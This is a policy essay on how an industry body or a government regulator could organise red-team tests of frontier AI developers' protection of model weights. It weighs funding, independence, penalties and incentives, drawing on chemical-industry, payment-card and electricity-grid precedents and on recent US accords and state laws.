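Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would limit industry money more than Thomas would. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which they wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, proposes splitting the body's work into three functions. Nobody with a stake in AI would pay for writing the standards, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations.

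For threat-led tests, a neutral source could pay for setting the rules on scope, severity and repairs. Developers might jointly fund a practice cluster where red teams could learn to attack AI systems without endangering a real one. A research organisation such as RAND could then manage the tests. Developers would still provide most of the money, but they would no longer fund the decisions they would most like to influence.

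It isn't clear who would provide neutral funding. Thomas considers congressional funding unstable, and charitable foundations have their own priorities. But writing standards costs much less than testing, so a modest fund might be enough. A multi-year grant made before the first rules existed would protect the drafting better than a larger grant made later.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an independent majority can weaken through "composition drift", as its members acquire new interests over the years. A director might join as a professor and later advise a cloud company. Yearly disclosure would reveal this, and the director could lose the independent seat if the new tie was serious. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest seats for allied governments, which would be unusually valuable here because British and European authorities have far more experience of threat-led testing than the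 American AI industry.

### The case for a government regulator

Some people would skip the industry body. Amodei proposed in June that a federal agency should regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Coin Insider reports that outside auditors would have to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that automates its own research. The agency could block or reverse a release. Amodei also called for strict protection of model weights, which Hassabis treats as good practice in his essay.

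A public regulator would remove several ways for developers to capture the body. Developers couldn't cut its budget by resigning or vote on who counted as a frontier developer. It would also have the authority to require a test at an inconvenient time. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has nevertheless joined Google and OpenAI in planning SAFA, presumably because a private body seems quicker to set up.

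Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give an agency the flexibility of a self-regulatory organization, but never has. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, far more than civil servants earn, and an agency's leaders now serve at the president's pleasure. Aviation is also an awkward model, given the conflicts of interest that came to light after the Boeing crashes.

The argument about pay is weaker for threat-led tests than for model evaluations. A government organiser wouldn't employ the attackers, so it would need only a few test managers. Even twelve, enough to test six developers at once, would cost $12 million a year at Thomas's figure. Protecting the managers from political pressure and persuading developers to let them in would be harder than paying them.

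### Which safeguards close which route

Suppose a developer that pays 30 percent of the organising body's budget asks the body to postpone the developer's test by six months and leave out its newest data centre. A majority of independent directors could refuse both requests, but they may find reasons to agree if they know that refusing might cost the body that money.

Outside funding would remove that worry, but it wouldn't help if the staff member advising the board had recently worked for the developer and sincerely thought the data centre was unimportant. A second opinion from an outside engineer, and a waiting period before staff could handle tests of former employers, would help more.

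Secure tenure would protect a lenient director or head of testing as well as one who said no to developers, so the body would need to choose these people carefully and allow dismissal for misconduct or undisclosed conflicts of interest. Tenure matters most for the head of testing, who would make many small decisions that never reached the board.

Public minutes could record the developer's request for a delay and a narrower scope, its reasons and each director's vote. The body would have to publish them only after the test, to avoid warning the defenders, and leave out the data centre's name, to avoid helping thieves. Directors might still settle difficult matters privately before the meeting, but private agreements would be less useful if every exemption were invalid without a recorded vote.

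| Route to capture | Independent majority | Outside funding | Secure tenure | Public minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders write the rules | Strong, if the directors take office before the drafting | Strong, if it pays for the drafting | Some help | Reveal who asked for each exemption |
| Founders pay | Little help while the body needs their money | Strong | Protects people who offend a large contributor | Some help, if they include the accounts |
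| Founders supply staff | Can impose waiting periods | Pays for permanent staff | Strong for the head of testing | Little help |
| Founders define "frontier developer" | Strong, if some directors understand smaller and open developers | Little help | Little help | Strong, if they include the criteria and reasons |
| Members can leave | Little help | Keeps tests of other members going | Little help | Expose the threat, but may not stop it |

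SAFA's founders could adopt an independent majority, secure tenure and public minutes without waiting for Congress. Outside funding would take longer, and a compulsory levy would need a law. In the meantime, developers could commit several years' fees in advance to an account that none of them controlled.

None of the four safeguards stops a developer from leaving. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting funding and access into the same multi-year agreement so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Such a contract could make a departing developer pay the rest of its fees, but forcing the company to let a red team onto its network would probably be much harder.

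## What makes a developer take part and fix its weaknesses

A voluntary scheme depends on four separate decisions by each developer, not just the decision to stay in. The same pressure may not work on all four.

| Decision | Why a developer might refuse | What might persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Tests cost money, and outsiders learn its weaknesses | Rivals have joined, or customers ask for an attestation |
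| Accept a hard scope | A harder test is more likely to end badly | The public summary lists what the testers left out |
| Repair what the testers find | Repairs take money and engineers and may delay a launch | Fear of theft, or of a penalty |
| Stay after a bad result | Leaving ends the embarrassment | Leaving would cost more than the repairs |

Heavy penalties for a bad result would encourage repairs but discourage companies from joining or agreeing to a demanding test scope. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe a similar tension in voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which need many members but also strict conditions of entry. A testing scheme could ease the problem by penalising developers for refusing a test or leaving a flaw unfixed, but not for having the flaw.

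### When a repair is worth its cost

A purely self-interested developer will fix a weakness if the fix costs less than the expected penalty for leaving it open plus the expected loss the fix avoids, or C < qF + dL. C is the cost of the fix, including any delay. F is the penalty, and q is the chance of having to pay it. L is what a theft would cost the developer, and d is how much the fix lowers the chance of a theft.

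Suppose a red team reaches the model weights through a badly protected backup system. The numbers in this example are invented. Replacing the system would cost $20 million and delay a launch by two weeks, at $15 million a week, for a total cost of $50 million. It would cut the chance of a theft over the next three years from 4 percent to 1 percent. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion, so the repair would save it an expected $30 million. Without a penalty, the developer would be $20 million better off leaving the weakness unfixed.

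A theft would also hurt the public. If it did them $5 billion of damage, the repair would save them an expected $150 million, three times its cost. The developer has no financial reason to count that saving unless a court or regulator could make it pay for the damage.

The body could close the gap with a penalty of more than $20 million, but a voluntary member can resign instead of paying. If resigning would cost the developer $15 million in lost customers and bad publicity, no penalty can put more than $15 million of pressure on it, which is $5 million too little to make the repair worthwhile. Raising the cost of resigning, for instance by getting customers to ask for the attestation, may therefore do more good than larger fines.

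Developers are also more likely to fix weaknesses when repairs are cheaper. If the developer could install the new backup system during a planned pause, it would avoid the delay and pay only $20 million, less than the $30 million it expects to save, so no penalty would be necessary. Real managers don't know these probabilities and may care more about their reputations than these figures reflect. But the example shows why a developer might fix a forgotten password quickly but argue for years about expensive changes to a data centre.

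### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The best-known evidence on voluntary schemes without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year.

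*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox added up the toxic emissions each facility reported to the EPA, weighting 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. They compared each total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in the same line of business.

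Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. The second result is less certain, because the difference in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' improvement, but were cautious about saying it had slowed it. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

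The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an industry association could have cited its members' progress as proof that the programme worked. Developers' security will probably improve over the next few years too, with or without an industry scheme. To learn whether the scheme helps, someone would need to compare members with non-members, which is hard with so few developers.

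Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, depending on the statistical method. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Developers might likewise fix weaknesses that threaten their own business and neglect those that would mainly harm the public.

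### Who joins, and who leaves

Poor performers have a reason to join a scheme that can't penalise them. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike to outsiders. After an accident, a member can also use its participation to argue that it wasn't negligent.

In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, for chemical manufacturers, chemical distributors, forestry and textiles. They found signs that heavier polluters tended to join unless a programme could credibly threaten to expel members. A testing scheme that gave every member the same attestation could similarly attract developers with weak security. There are few frontier developers, so a weak one is less likely to go unnoticed, but outsiders still can't see how well each one protects its model weights.

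Pressure can also drive members out. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the chemical association at first set no deadline for adopting its practices, and only an outside consultant knew each company's progress. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow companies to one of its committees. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, though the association said it had never expelled anyone. The association could lose a few of its roughly 190 members, but an AI scheme with only six could not.

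### What outside certification changed

The chemical association responded to the criticism. By 2002 it had a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required outside certification for Responsible Care as a whole.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared participants in a voluntary program with other chemical plants before and after the program introduced third-party certification. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the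 probability or severity of accidents. Both studies accounted for possible differences between companies that chose to take part and those that didn't.

King was more optimistic in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He wrote that the association had also introduced a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short, and that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic chemicals. The later studies test certification more directly because they measured emissions and accidents before and after the 2005 change.

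Part of the explanation may be what the certifiers looked at. Nash reports that in the association's earlier, optional verification scheme, reviewers would check that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but not whether the plan worked. A red team would find out whether a developer's defences worked, so it could tell the developer much more than the chemical certifiers told their clients. But a developer facing a $50 million repair would still need a reason to make it.

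### Card companies enforce security by contract

Private companies can penalize customers who depend on them. Any shop that accepts payment cards must follow a security standard maintained by a council that Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks founded in 2006. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank that processes its card payments, and the bank's contract lets it pass the fine on to the shop. In the worst case, the shop loses the right to accept cards, which would cost most shops far more than fixing any security weakness.

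Large merchants also need a yearly assessment, usually from an approved security firm that they choose and pay. Several companies suffered huge thefts soon after passing one. Assessors certified the payment processor Heartland in April 2008, and the next January it disclosed that intruders had got into its systems. Prosecutors later said that about 130 million card numbers had been stolen. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, intruders began stealing the details of about 40 million cards. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff didn't act on them in time. A covert test might have revealed that weakness, which checking whether the software was installed would miss.

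After Heartland's breach, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors, then restored it within a few months. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found to be complying with the standard at the time of its breach. That may have been true, since security can lapse quickly after an assessment. But customers can't rely on an assessor's approval if it counts only until there is a breach. A body that organises AI tests should expect the same temptation to protect its reputation by deciding, after a theft, that the developer had broken the rules.

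These cases don't prove that the card rules fail, because nobody knows how many more thefts there would have been without them. The card networks have a strong reason to enforce the rules, since fraud costs their member banks money and makes people less willing to use cards. No company in AI is in quite the same position. A cloud provider doesn't lose money each time a thief runs a stolen model, and may earn some if the thief rents its servers.

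### NERC's penalties and the law behind them

For decades, the body that became NERC, the electricity industry's enforcer, wrote voluntary standards for the grid. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of those standards. In 2005 Congress allowed a private body to enforce standards under federal supervision, and NERC's first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

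NERC drafts standards with the industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. The Commission can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. Under NERC's supervision, regional bodies audit the companies. A company that has broken a rule must propose a repair plan with dates, and the auditors check that it has finished the work. A company can't avoid these duties by resigning from NERC, because the law imposes them.

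The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the limit has since risen with inflation. At the original rate, leaving the backup system in the example unrepaired for 21 days could cost more than the $20 million the developer saves. In practice NERC asks for much less. In 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations by one company, or about $79,000 each, and withheld the company's name. Still, the company can expect the auditors to return, so it can't just pay the fine and leave the flaw unrepaired.

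NERC's security standards also show that a rule with penalties can require too little. For the most critical systems, they require an active search for weaknesses at least once every three years, and a company may do this in a test environment instead of on its live network. They don't require a covert attack that imitates a real adversary. A government that gave an AI body NERC's powers would still have to make sure the test was demanding.

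### What the Accord asks for

The White House Accord is the closest thing American developers have to a common set of promises. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign, so neither group includes all the companies that a testing scheme would ideally cover. The Accord's text, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), describes four layers of controls and audits. The companies added dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December.

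| Layer | What each company promises | Date | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop models breaking into other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and powers |
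| External auditor | To have an outsider assess the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what access they get and when they must finish |
| Board committee | To oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The Accord doesn't require any test of a developer's defences against theft, so a company could keep all four promises without learning whether someone could copy its model's weights. The Accord mentions cybersecurity only as something a model might threaten. Its promise to stop models entering "technical systems in unintended ways" is about protecting other people's computers from the model.

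The Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers in 2023, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). These included a promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and disloyal staff, but not a promise to let anyone test that protection.

The Accord also has no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even some of the December dates are not firm. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*,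 companies only "will aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the end of January. According to Stan, the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord could still help an industry test get started. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that the text allows for its measures to become law later. The signatories could use those meetings to add a threat-led test to the auditor's work. The board committee would be a suitable recipient of the results, since it is already responsible for making sure the problems are fixed.

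### What three state laws add

State laws give developers' own promises some legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It doesn't require an outside audit or a simulated attack. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so the law might not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its most valuable model.

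SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote into its framework that it would undergo an industry-run test every two years and finish the agreed repairs on time, California's attorney general could enforce that promise without a new law. But a $1 million fine would do little to make a developer carry out a $50 million repair, and the developer could remove the promise from its framework if it published its reasons.

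New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The law places a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks it supervises to carry out yearly penetration tests, so the office's staff should at least understand what a good security test looks like.

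Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can often meet a general requirement by reviewing documents and interviewing staff, so the audits may not include a test attack. But auditors will still need evidence about security, and they could use results from an industry scheme if it produced its first ones by early 2028. That would give developers another reason to take part.

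### Buying, supplying and insuring

Customers, suppliers and insurers could also make it more costly to leave a weakness unfixed. In the invented example, the developer would repair its backup system only if leaving it unrepaired cost $20 million more. The figures below are also hypothetical.

| Consequence of not repairing | Expected cost to the developer | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A certain fine of $1 million | $1 million | No |
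| An insurer adds $4 million a year to the premium for three years | $12 million | No |
| A 50 percent chance of losing a government contract that earns $30 million in profit | $15 million | No |
| A 25 percent chance that a cloud provider delays a new cluster, costing $120 million | $30 million | Yes |
| A certain four-week hold on a release, at $15 million a week | $60 million | Yes |

The fine, the higher premium and the risk to the contract would together come to $28 million, so several small incentives could together persuade a developer to take part and fix its weaknesses if they all depended on the same test.

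Government purchasing is probably the easiest incentive to arrange. An executive order issued with the AI Action Plan in July 2025 already requires US agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The federal programme that approves cloud services also requires yearly penetration tests. An agency could ask for a threat-led test in the same way.

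The condition would have to cover every copy of the model's weights, including those on research clusters, not just the service the government uses. Officials might also hesitate to cancel a contract for a model their own staff used every day. A rule that stopped new purchases until the developer fixed the weaknesses would be easier to carry out.

Suppliers have more power over developers, because a company that can't get chips or servers can't train its next model. Trade associations have used business relationships this way before. Under the chemical distributors' code, Nash notes, members are to stop selling to customers whose practices are inconsistent with it. A cloud provider could similarly require developers, by contract, to take the test and complete the repairs before renting more capacity.

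But the big cloud companies also develop models, and a developer would suspect a competitor's motives for holding back servers. Pitofsky, in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, warns that courts won't accept self-regulation designed to exclude innovative rivals, but also argues that outdated readings of the law shouldn't block well-intended schemes. A provider would face less legal risk acting alone than with others, but its customer might move to a provider without such a clause. Chip makers have less influence after delivery, since they can't easily take chips back. Developers that own their data centres and design their own chips, as Google does, would feel little pressure from cloud providers or chip makers.

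AI developers have no jointly owned insurer like the one that helped keep nuclear companies in INPO. An ordinary insurer would struggle to price coverage for the theft of a model, since few cases are known and the weights have no agreed value. Policies often exclude war and some attacks by states, so the insurer may lose least from the attacks that matter most. It would also care mainly about losses it had to pay, which might not include most of the harm to the public.

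Lawsuits could give insurers more reason to care about developers' security. Duball reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Those risks mostly concern harm that a model does to others. If courts also held developers responsible for harm done with stolen models, L in the repair condition would rise, and insurers would want to know whether a red team had reached the weights.

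The government could also use its influence over releases by holding a model back until its developer fixes serious weaknesses. Early access under the June executive order is voluntary, but Skadden advises companies to consider allowing for it in their launch plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Developers can't plan for unpublished criteria, and officials could use the power to block releases to favour one company over another.

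### The case for leaving penalties to government

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal system in which only the government imposes binding consequences. ARI accepts that developers have the most expertise and should contribute to the standards, but it objects to letting them decide what is adequate, because a company that sets its own commitments can weaken them when they become inconvenient.

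Under the plan, only government examiners would at first check whether each developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. If enough capable private firms existed, they could later take over some of the compliance checks, but the government would always decide whether a framework was good enough. It would accredit the firms and inspect their work, and developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator ran. The firms could not write rules or punish anyone, and ARI insists that they would not form a "self-regulating guild".

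The plan also limits the government. An emergency order to halt a dangerous activity would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. No developer would be penalized just for making a truthful disclosure, and this rule would suit a threat-led test too.

ARI's argument is strongest for expensive repairs. An industry body can't enforce a penalty that is worse for a developer than leaving, but a developer can't leave a federal regulator's jurisdiction as easily. A public authority can also consider harm to people who have no contract with the developer. King and Lenox similarly concluded from the chemical industry that penalties may need to come from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to judge fairly and understand what they are judging. They thought these could include private certifiers or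 the press as well as regulators, so their evidence doesn't support ARI's rule that only government may impose binding consequences.

The plan would also need an addition before it could support threat-led tests. Its five compulsory risk areas don't include theft of model weights. They cover biological, nuclear and similar weapons, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI that acts outside human control. Examiners might look at security as part of a developer's general safety practices, but ARI doesn't require them to attack the developer's systems.

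Supporters of an industry test can reply that a law may take years. According to Duball, Congress is at an impasse and President Trump still opposes federal AI legislation. Meanwhile, developers could run tests and learn how long they take, which scopes are realistic and what repairs cost. A later law could adopt a method that had already worked, as the EU did when it drew on the voluntary TIBER-EU framework. Even a test with no penalties would find some weaknesses that developers were willing to fix.

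A voluntary test could make legislation less likely. Nash suggests that industry codes work mainly to deflect regulation, and legislators may see little urgency if every developer can show an attestation. Publishing the number of overdue repairs to serious weaknesses, without naming the developers, would make it harder to present incomplete work as a success. The organising body could also set clear deadlines and define a completed repair in its rules, so that a regulator could adopt them directly.

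NERC's history supports both sides. Its voluntary standards gave Congress a starting point, but Congress made them enforceable only after a highly visible blackout. The theft of a model may not give developers and legislators such a clear warning.
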